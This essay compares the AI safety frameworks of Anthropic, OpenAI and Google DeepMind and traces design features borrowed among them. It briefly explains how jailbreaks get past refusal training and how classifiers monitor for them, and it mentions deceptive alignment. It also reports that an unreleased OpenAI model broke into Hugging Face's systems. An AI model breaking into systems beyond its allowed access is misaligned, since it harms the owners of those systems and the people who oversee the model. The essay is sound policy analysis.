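# Borrowing of design features among the AI safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

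## What are the three frameworks, and when did each version appear?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities its models might acquire, commits to testing for them, and sets out the protective measures required if a model has them. Three of the leading developers publish one: Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework (PF), and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Other companies followed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote its own guide to such policies in 2023. Its later comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve developers with a published framework.

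The frameworks deal with rare and extreme harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, destructive cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The labs cover more ordinary problems with other rules, such as Anthropic's usage policy and Google's AI Principles. Between 2023 and 2025 the three documents became more similar in structure and vocabulary. Judging whether the labs took ideas from one another first requires knowing what each framework does and when each version appeared.

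### One model, three steps

The second edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the mechanism unusually plainly. Its central term is the capability threshold, a level of ability that the lab specifies in advance. A model that reaches it poses meaningfully more risk under the existing protections, so the lab has to strengthen them. These protections, called safeguards, are measures against misuse by customers, misbehaviour by the model itself, and theft of its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind often write "mitigations" for much the same thing.

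Before a model exists, the lab first writes down which capabilities would worry it. In 2024 Anthropic named the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It reasoned that many more people could then do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

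The second step is testing. Thorough tests take time, so the lab needs a rule for when a new model is different enough to need them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI based this rule on effective compute, a measure of a model's scale that multiplies the raw computation spent on training by the gains from better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), three times the computation and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". If the lab trained M with three times the computation of its last fully tested model, and with algorithms twice as efficient, M would have six times that model's effective compute.

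Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second trigger was based on time because Anthropic had no metric for what those improvements add. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower threshold, requiring evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, and otherwise as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change.

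The burden of proof matters more than the frequency of testing. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced outsider might add later. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so an ambiguous result counted against the model.

If the result is ambiguous, the third step is to apply the safeguards required at the threshold. M needs misuse protections that withstand persistent attempts to bypass them, and security that keeps its weights from attackers without state backing. Alongside this upgrade, the lab tests M again to confirm that it does not also need the next set of safeguards. If the lab cannot put the required measures in place immediately, it must act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

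### Three designs

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Each level has a deployment standard for how people use a model and a security standard for protecting its weights. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. Before then, the term also described the models themselves, as in "an ASL-2 model". The third edition, published in February 2026, gave the levels a smaller role. Anthropic now uses them only for safeguards it already maintains, because it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". For future models, the policy instead has a table of four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do as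 a company, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone.

The beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked four categories of risk (cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded a model low, medium, high or critical in each. In cybersecurity, for example, a low-risk model helped attackers only with routine tasks such as translation, while a medium-risk model made skilled operators markedly more productive, for instance by saving them more than half their time on key tasks. A high-risk model could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against hardened targets without human intervention. A critical-risk model could develop working exploits for unknown flaws across all software projects, or plan and carry out novel attacks given a single high-level goal.

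OpenAI graded every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. M, which can guide someone who has taken an introductory biology course in making a weapon, would score high at first. OpenAI would keep it inside the company, under tighter security, until safeguards brought the grade down to medium. The second version of the framework, from April 2025, keeps two operative thresholds, High and Critical.

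Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer does nothing about it. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) placed them in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Under the current version, Google identifies a CCL by looking for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause such harm along a foreseeable path (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). This version has five CCLs, one each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. The lower AI research level covers a model that substantially accelerates progress, and the higher covers one that can fully automate the work of any research team at Google devoted to improving AI.

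M would reach the first of these thresholds, which Google calls "CBRN uplift level 1", if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google recommends a particular level of security for models that cross it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the steps Google would take with M: identify the risk, assess it before safeguards, apply safeguards, assess what remains, and decide whether to accept it. The review finds these steps easier to follow than in earlier versions, but criticises the framework for not saying who makes each decision or who can block a release.

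For the same M, Anthropic thus arrives at a set of safeguards, OpenAI at a grade and Google DeepMind at a decision about residual risk. The frameworks are similar enough that one company can adopt a feature of another's, though often under a new name.

### The versions

Anthropic's changelog gives the date and a description of each edition of its policy. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives the dates of the four editions of its framework. The changes described below for the second and third of these come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and the company's announcement of version 3.0 (2025).

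| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Anthropic publishes the first edition, built on AI Safety Levels. |
| 18 December 2023 | PF beta | OpenAI grades four categories of risk from low to critical. |
| 17 May 2024 | FSF 1.0 | Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels in four areas. |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Anthropic separates capability thresholds from ASLs, which now describe safeguards only. |
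| 4 February 2025 | FSF 2.0 | Google DeepMind takes up deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides aims of its own, beside misuse. |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Anthropic adds a CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits its AI research threshold in two. |
| 15 April 2025 | PF version 2 | OpenAI reduces its four grades to two operative thresholds, High and Critical. |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Anthropic takes sophisticated insiders out of the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. |
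| 22 September 2025 | FSF 3.0 | Google DeepMind sharpens its CCL definitions and describes its risk assessment in more detail. |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Anthropic rewrites the policy, separates its own plans from advice to the industry, and introduces Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated research and states that it may pause work in cases the policy does not list. |
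| 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.1 | Google adds a lower class of "tracked" levels and raises the recommended security for misuse risks. |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Anthropic revises its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Anthropic revises the automated research threshold again and limits who must receive unredacted Risk Reports. |

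Anthropic published its framework first, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Anthropic has published nine editions, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. This difference skews comparisons of who had an idea first. An idea that OpenAI adopted in early 2024 could not appear in a new edition of its framework until April 2025, whereas Anthropic could publish new ideas in October 2024 and again in March 2025. The table gives publication dates, and a lab may have followed a practice for months before publishing it.

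The gaps between release dates also limit which versions could have influenced others. OpenAI released its second version only fifteen days after RSP 2.1, which left little time to study that text and revise its own. RSP 2.0 was six months old by then and FSF 2.0 was ten weeks old, so they are likelier sources for anything OpenAI borrowed. FSF 2.0 came out sixteen weeks after RSP 2.0.

Version numbers don't reliably indicate the size of a change. Anthropic describes RSP 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and RSP 3.1 as mostly clarification, and the three editions after that are narrow amendments. But FSF 3.1, also a point release, created a new class of threshold. It raised the recommended protection for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks to what Google calls Security Level 2+. This level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the second level of a security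 scale from the research institute RAND.

### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic's version in force is RSP 3.4, the latest edition with an established text. The structure of version 3 was certainly still in use in the autumn, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a completed goal, on testing its own safeguards, from the roadmap introduced in RSP 3.0. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July, so another small revision late in the year would not be surprising.

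Google's current version is FSF 3.1. Rijo notes that it was still the newest version on the company's list in late September, and Google was using it in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on Google's newest frontier model, assesses the model separately against critical levels and tracked levels, and tracked levels were added to the framework in version 3.1. The text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind", but the framework is the same one.

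OpenAI is the harder case because it has announced a replacement for its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported the rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates from 2023. The company presented the change as part of a wider tightening of standards and denied that the breach alone had prompted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates OpenAI's own statement to 18 August and quotes its softer description of the change, a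 plan to "evolve" the framework.

There is no sign that OpenAI has published the new version. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The link there for "our Preparedness Framework" leads to the announcement of the April 2025 version. So OpenAI made the most serious classification in the framework's history under the old text, two weeks after saying that it was replacing that text. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new edition, although OpenAI did announce a revision of its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, in that period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's precautions from training to release, and none of its headings concerns a revised framework.

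The evidence for this is the lack of any announcement of a new version, and it is weaker after mid-November. But OpenAI gave the 2025 version a dedicated announcement, and is unlikely to release the successor to its main safety document without one. On the public record, version 2 of April 2025 is therefore still in force about twenty months later, with its replacement pending.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate compliance frameworks for their legal duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google appears to have kept everything in one document. The table of versions omits the compliance frameworks because they are not editions of the RSP or the PF.

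## What counts as evidence that one lab borrowed from another?

Publication dates show which framework could have influenced which. They don't show that one lab copied another, because two labs can end up with the same feature in several other ways.

### Four explanations for a likeness

The simplest explanation is direct borrowing: people at one lab read a competitor's framework and take a feature from it, with or without rewording.

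Two labs may also have used the same outside template. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an unusually clear example of such a template. It is a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, with example language and blanks to fill in, and METR placed it in the public domain. Two labs that copied the same passages from it would match word for word even if neither had read the other's framework. METR based the sample mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and to a lesser extent on its own comparison of companies' published policies. An idea could therefore pass from one lab to another through METR's documents without the second lab knowing where it came from.

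A common legal duty can have the same effect with more force. OpenAI (2026) wrote its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. If a passage there resembles one in Google's framework, both companies may be complying with the same rule. Dates help here, since a rule can't explain a feature that labs published before anyone had drafted the rule. The relevant date is that of the draft, because a legal text can shape other documents before it is final. METR, for example, based an earlier version of its sample on the third draft of the EU code.

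Finally, the labs may have found the same answer independently. Anyone who plans to test models for dangerous abilities has to decide when to test and what to do about a bad result. METR found in March 2025 that all twelve developers with a published policy planned to update it, eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Finding one of these features in two frameworks is almost no evidence of a link between them. A shared rare feature is stronger evidence, particularly if a competent team would be unlikely to think of it independently.

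Even the common features may not have been developed independently. METR says it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one. A single feature can have more than one explanation.

### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence is a statement by the adopting lab that names the document it drew on. This all but rules out coincidence and establishes the direction of influence, though not its extent. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one set of criteria as "informed in part by" a framework from Meta. OpenAI also says that its adoption of two kinds of report "parallels" Anthropic's policy, which is a weaker claim because two policies can be similar without one having influenced the other. A footnote added out of courtesy can also overstate the influence, and a lab that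 borrowed heavily may give no credit at all.

General acknowledgements are less useful as evidence. OpenAI lists "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the things that gave it a clearer view of how to approach risk, citing only Anthropic's policy as an example. This shows that OpenAI studied other companies' frameworks, but not whether a particular feature came from a particular peer.

The next grade of evidence is a textual match, where a later document repeats distinctive wording, numbers or structure without acknowledgement. The longer and more unusual the shared passage, the stronger the evidence. The phrase "severe harm" appearing in two frameworks is not evidence of borrowing, but ten identical words in the same order, or the same arbitrary number, are hard to explain by chance. Such a match shows that the texts are connected, but not whether the later lab copied the earlier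 one or both copied a third text. The absence of a match proves little, because an editor can borrow an idea and rewrite every sentence.

The weakest grade of evidence is order in time alone, where one lab published before another and nothing else suggests a link. For example, the policy of Magic, a company that builds AI models for coding, treated automated AI research and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) as separate threats. OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category along similar lines in April 2025. Magic came first, as METR's comparison from March 2025 confirms. But METR also listed the two threats separately in that comparison, and OpenAI gave its own reasons for the split, including that it measures self-improvement with different tests. The order of publication therefore shows only that OpenAI could have borrowed from Magic. Order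 in time is more useful for ruling out borrowing, since a lab cannot have copied from a publication that did not yet exist.

The first lab to publish an idea did not necessarily invent it. Companies circulate drafts, meet at industry bodies and hire one another's staff, and they seldom leave a public record of the ideas they exchange. OpenAI says that its risk assessment takes in feedback from academics, independent experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows part of this exchange. Under the heading "current consensus", it lists several ways to define a threshold: by a model's capabilities, by the likelihood or severity of harm, by the computation used in training, or by outcomes described as threat scenarios. The brief appeared in May 2025, after the frameworks of Meta and OpenAI discussed below, but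 because a consensus forms before it is written down, the discussions behind the brief may be older than either framework.

### OpenAI's five criteria and Meta's four

The criteria that OpenAI credits partly to Meta are a good test of these grades because we already know roughly what the answer should be. OpenAI uses them to choose which capabilities to monitor most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta (2025) had published four criteria for a similar purpose in its Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 of which is dated 3 February 2025. OpenAI published its criteria ten weeks later.

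| OpenAI's criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the catastrophe, with scenarios along it that Meta can simulate. | There is a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. | Came across, without the simulation requirement |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. | OpenAI's own |
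| Severe | Called "catastrophic": effects are large, devastating and potentially irreversible. | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. | Renamed and given numbers |
| Net new | Existing tools and resources cannot bring about the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. | The same test, but leaving out frontier AI; tools from 2021 are the example. | Came across with a different baseline |
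| Instantaneous or irremediable | The impact is immediate, or no feasible remedy exists. | The same | Came across almost word for word |

The clearest match is in the last row. Both companies begin the definition with "The outcome is such that once realized, its" and end it with "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI changed "catastrophic impacts" to "severe harms" and little else. The shared label, "instantaneous or irremediable", is equally strong evidence. Many people worry about harms that are sudden or beyond repair, but it's hard to believe that two teams would independently combine those ideas under that name.

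"Net new" also kept its name, its opening words and its list of scale, actor and cost, but the companies compare the model with different things. Meta refers only to "existing tools and resources". Elsewhere, its framework describes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The comparison group in these studies may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If Meta reads "net new" in the same way, every dangerous model already on the market makes the next one look less new. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when Meta released the document, calls this way of measuring uplift a loophole because Meta could deploy a model if an existing one was already dangerous in similar ways.

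OpenAI's wording closes that gap. Suppose a competitor's model already lets a novice carry out a kind of attack that used to require an expert. On the broad reading of Meta's criterion, the risk is no longer net new, because the novice can do this with existing resources. OpenAI asks instead what the novice could have done without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. The novice could not have carried out the attack, so the risk stays on the list. OpenAI does allow for competitors' models, but in a separate provision on safeguards rather than in choosing which risks to track.

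The evidence of borrowing is weaker for "severe". All safety frameworks deal with grave harm, so on this criterion alone, the only evidence would be which framework came first. OpenAI added the figures, which Meta's criterion doesn't include.

OpenAI's "measurable" has no counterpart among Meta's four labels and takes no wording from Meta's list. OpenAI may still have adapted it from Meta's definition of "plausible". That definition required scenarios that Meta could simulate, which Meta said kept its approach practical and based on evidence. OpenAI left out that half of the definition and added a separate requirement for tests. But any company with an evaluation programme would want to measure what it tracks, so "OpenAI's own" is the safer label.

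The two companies also apply their criteria to different things. Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It lists catastrophes to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. OpenAI took the criteria from that design but applies them to whole areas of capability, such as cybersecurity.

The criteria affected which risks OpenAI tracked. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category partly because the risk was "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", and it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks there did not fit the criteria. The evidence does not show that OpenAI also took its choice of risks from Meta. In the footnote, OpenAI credits Meta only for the criteria. Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which make up two of OpenAI's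 three Tracked Categories, but OpenAI was already tracking both areas in 2023. The third category, self-improvement, was not among Meta's risk areas.

This is one of the best-supported cases that a comparison of frameworks can offer, because a footnote acknowledges the borrowing and the wording is close. The wording alone would still connect the two documents, but a draft that both companies had seen would explain the similarity about as well as borrowing would. The footnote's phrase "informed in part" is too vague to show which criteria were borrowed, so a reader needs Meta's text to see that three came across nearly intact while "measurable" probably did not.

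### Sources outside the three labs

Someone who compared only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would wrongly credit OpenAI with originating the five criteria in its April 2025 framework, because nothing like them appears earlier in the three labs' frameworks. OpenAI's change log lists the criteria among the key changes without mentioning Meta, which is credited only in a footnote several pages earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* likewise introduced the criteria as part of OpenAI's more systematic evaluation process. If Anthropic or Google then adopted a "net new" test, someone comparing only the three labs would trace it to OpenAI, although Meta would be at least as plausible a source.

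Such a comparison also leaves out companies other than Meta. Nine of the twelve developers on METR's list are outside the three labs, and several of them published policies at about the same time as Meta. *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted a cluster of policies within a week, as companies tried to show before the next summit, in Paris, that they were keeping their Seoul promises. OpenAI therefore had many more published frameworks to draw on in April 2025 than when it wrote its first version.

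A lab can also borrow from one that earlier borrowed from it. Meta released the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). On the framework's opening page, Meta says it will outline the "safeguards we expect to need" and how it will check that they are good enough and prove this to outsiders. OpenAI had written a nearly identical sentence a year earlier. Both companies also describe some risks as needing more "research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Meta does not credit OpenAI in either passage, so the evidence is a textual match, though a strong one.

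Meta kept its four criteria in the new version but changed the definition of "net new". An outcome now qualifies if existing tools and resources could not produce it "without access to general-purpose AI". OpenAI had written "without access to frontier AI". Meta's February 2025 version already contained the main part of the definition, but OpenAI's version that April was the first to exclude AI from the baseline.

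## Where did separate capability and safeguards reports come from?

A footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, just before the one that credits Meta, links two of the framework's new documents to Anthropic's policy. One report covers whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the other covers whether the safeguards required at that threshold are in place and work. Anthropic introduced this pair of reports in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted it six months later. But OpenAI had been the first to publish a method for assessing a model without its safeguards and then with them.

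### Scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI (2023) recorded the beta's two grades for each category of risk, pre-mitigation and post-mitigation, on a Scorecard. For the pre-mitigation grade, OpenAI tested the base model with prompts designed to bring out its best performance. It also tested versions fine-tuned for the relevant kind of misuse, with no protections in place. For the post-mitigation grade, it ran the same evaluations on the model with its protections added, again looking for the worst case it knew of. OpenAI used the pre-mitigation grade to decide how tightly to secure the model and which protections to develop, and the post-mitigation grade to decide whether to release it.

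OpenAI's Preparedness team maintained the Scorecard and sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The report combined test results, forecasts and signs of misuse, and the team used it to propose protective measures. Its timing was not tied to the release of particular models. To change a grade, the team submitted a case to the advisory group, then leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Although OpenAI had separate scores at the end of 2023, it did not produce separate reports or require anyone to argue in writing that the protections on a given model were good enough.

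In version 2, OpenAI stopped re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. In its change log, it calls this a "flawed approach" and promises a more thorough assessment of each safeguard instead. OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw there, but an invented example shows the likely problem. Suppose a test has 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and the unprotected model answers 80 correctly. After OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests, it answers only five, but it still has the knowledge. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals, may recover most of the 80 answers. In the beta, OpenAI planned to look for the worst case on the protected model, so its testers could have tried jailbreaks. Even so, a single score doesn't separate how much the model knows from how well OpenAI has guarded it.

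The method can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose OpenAI does not change the model's answers but gives access only to researchers it has vetted. The model scores 80 again, although the risk has fallen. The beta mentioned limiting access to trusted users as a potentially effective protection, but no test of the model itself could detect it. Such a test would also miss monitoring that catches a malicious customer after a few suspicious requests.

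Under Version 2, OpenAI measures capabilities and protections in different ways. It tests capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses. To assess protections, it may look at how much effort expert attackers need to break through, how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak, or how many accounts an attacker can open without detection. OpenAI also says that lowering a risk generally doesn't require making the model less capable. Because the two assessments depend on different evidence, it makes sense to report them separately, as Anthropic was already doing.

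### Anthropic's two reports

The first edition of Anthropic's policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Anthropic abandoned this approach in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Staff now had to write a new document, the Capability Report, making a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold.

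The report drew on a comprehensive assessment with four parts:

- Staff mapped the most likely and most damaging ways in which people could misuse the model, and argued that they had not left out any substantial threat.
- They ran tests that would give strong evidence if the model lacked the necessary skills.
- They tried to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, using a version without safety training.
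- They forecast, informally, whether further training or better techniques would raise the results before the next round of tests.

Anthropic hoped to finish all this, including the decision, within about a month of a model becoming different enough to need it.

The policy does not specify who wrote the report, but Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists the teams responsible for the underlying work: the Frontier Red Team for capability assessments, Trust & Safety for safeguards on deployed models, and Security and Compliance for protecting the weights. These teams presumably supplied most of the material.

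In a Capability Report, Anthropic staff had to document the findings, argue that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold and recommend what to do about deployment. Anthropic defined the report as a document attesting that the model was still suitable for its existing level of safeguards. If staff could not make that argument, the stronger safeguards applied.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. Other internal teams commented on each report, and Anthropic also asked outside experts for their views. This feedback was mainly meant to improve future assessments, although the two executives would probably ask for it before deciding a high-stakes case. If the executives chose to deploy the model, they had to send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and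 the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the policy did not require either body's approval.

If a model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic planned to write a separate Safeguards Report for each standard the model had to meet, arguing that the company had satisfied it. For the ASL-3 deployment standard, which concerns misuse, staff had to show that testers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. They also had to show that the company would find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would indicate that the risk remained acceptable. For the ASL-3 security standard, they had to show that the weights were well protected against groups such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic expected meeting the security standard to take roughly 5–10% of its workforce.

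The same two executives decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and they informed the same two bodies. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

Both reports were mainly for internal use. Most staff received summaries without the highly sensitive material, and a smaller group received nearly complete versions. Anthropic promised to publish summaries when it deployed a model. If it kept a model in-house or deployed it only in a limited way, it expected to give the evaluation details to a US government body instead.

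Anthropic said that collecting all the evidence in one place would give decision makers a fuller picture of the risk and make it easier to get feedback. It credited procedures from high-reliability industries, such as safety cases, but no other AI lab. OpenAI's before-and-after scores had been public for ten months by then, so they could have given Anthropic the idea of assessing capabilities and safeguards separately, but the only evidence that they did is the order of publication.

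Anthropic called its approach "exportable" and said it hoped other companies would draw inspiration from its policy when writing their own.

### OpenAI's footnote

OpenAI acknowledged the similarity in an April 2025 footnote, which reads in full, "For example, our adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP." The word "parallels" is weak evidence of borrowing on its own, but OpenAI attached the footnote to its general acknowledgement of "updated frameworks from industry peers", so "for example" marks the reports as something OpenAI learned from a competitor. The word "adoption" also suggests that the reports already existed elsewhere.

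The spelling is a small clue too. OpenAI's framework uses "Capabilities Report" in its body and change log, but the footnote uses "Capability Reports", which is Anthropic's usual name. Whoever wrote the footnote was probably thinking of Anthropic's text. This is weak evidence on its own, since Anthropic's policy also uses "Capabilities" once in naming the report.

A shared template is a less convincing explanation. Safety cases may have encouraged both companies to set out their arguments in writing, but they don't explain why both chose two documents with these names. The European Union's code of practice provides for a single report on each model. The evidence is strong enough to classify this as stated borrowing, at least for the names and the division into two reports.

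Version 2 introduced both Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports. The change log lists them in a single entry that begins with the word "Establish", and the beta contained neither. Some press coverage mistakenly presented Safeguards Reports as an addition to Capabilities Reports that OpenAI was already producing. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI had been running capability tests and planning monthly reports since 2023, and a Capabilities Report presents the results of similar tests. But if OpenAI had been writing Capabilities Reports since the beta, it would have originated half of the pair, and Anthropic might have borrowed from OpenAI.

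OpenAI also adopted the Safeguards Report before Anthropic had put the ASL-3 version into practice. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 when it introduced the reports, and it released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, a month after version 2 of OpenAI's framework came out. OpenAI was therefore borrowing a design that Anthropic had written into its policy but had little experience using.

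### Similar names for different documents

OpenAI's reports share their names with Anthropic's but work differently.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the capability report | Argue that the model is far enough below each threshold | Compile test results, with notes on how to interpret them |
| If the evidence is unclear | Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold. | The Safety Advisory Group can request deeper tests or use its judgement. |
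| Scope of a Safeguards Report | One required standard | One deployment |
| Purpose of a Safeguards Report | Argue that the safeguards satisfy the standard | Match each route to severe harm with safeguards, show how well they work, assess the remaining risk and note limitations |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides. |
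| Role of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports before deployment. | A board committee can request reports and review decisions; the board can reverse them. |
| What staff can see | Summaries for most staff, fuller versions for some | A summary of test results and recommendations, on request |
| What the public can see | Summaries of the reports when Anthropic deploys a model | The tests, the reasons for deployment and, above the High threshold, the safeguards |

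The largest difference is in the capability report. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and for each evaluation it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model had reached a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI does not require a written argument that the model is far from the threshold. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

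OpenAI adopted the capability report without Anthropic's burden of proof. Suppose a model scores just under the chosen level on a biology test, and the testers suspect that better prompting would have raised the score. At Anthropic, that suspicion could be enough to defeat the case for leaving the safeguards unchanged. At OpenAI, the testers would note it in the Capabilities Report, and the advisory group would decide how much it mattered. A cautious group might reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, but OpenAI's rules don't require it to.

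Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's Safeguards Report must include an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations in the evidence. Anthropic asked whether its safeguards met a standard, which could later turn out to be too weak. The remaining risk is close to what OpenAI's beta framework called post-mitigation risk, so OpenAI still requires an assessment of that risk, though it dropped its old method of measuring it.

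The reports also help OpenAI decide when to repeat the full process. A new product doesn't need it if an existing Safeguards Report already covers the product's risks, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. But if OpenAI changes the conditions, such as by letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing the weights, the old report may no longer apply. This suits a company that releases products often, which OpenAI gives as one reason for revising the framework.

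OpenAI fitted Anthropic's two documents into a decision process it already had. The people who receive the reports had much the same roles in the 2023 beta. An advisory group made recommendations, executives could decide without it, and a board could overrule them.

### The reports in practice

Anthropic first seriously tested the Safeguards Report with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. According to the models' system card, a public document about their testing and behaviour, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented the deployment and security standards. Anthropic had started this work before any model needed it. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company expected one of the next models might.

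Anthropic also published a Safeguards Report on protections against misuse. It focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic planned to use automated classifiers to filter out harmful exchanges as they happened, and more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts offline afterward. Some users could have access without the usual output restrictions. Running a dangerous-capability test on the protected model, as OpenAI had done for its beta scores, would show little about whether these layers worked together.

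OpenAI first applied its safeguards for High biological capability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the agent as High as a precaution. Anthropic's policy would have required the same precaution, although OpenAI had not written Anthropic's burden of proof into its own framework.

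The system card for ChatGPT agent covers both the capability tests and the safeguards. This is consistent with version 2 of the framework, in which OpenAI promised to publish the findings and an account of the safeguards but did not commit to releasing either report. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI addressed both subjects. It is harder for them to tell how closely the internal documents followed the framework, or whether the advisory group had asked for more evidence before the release.

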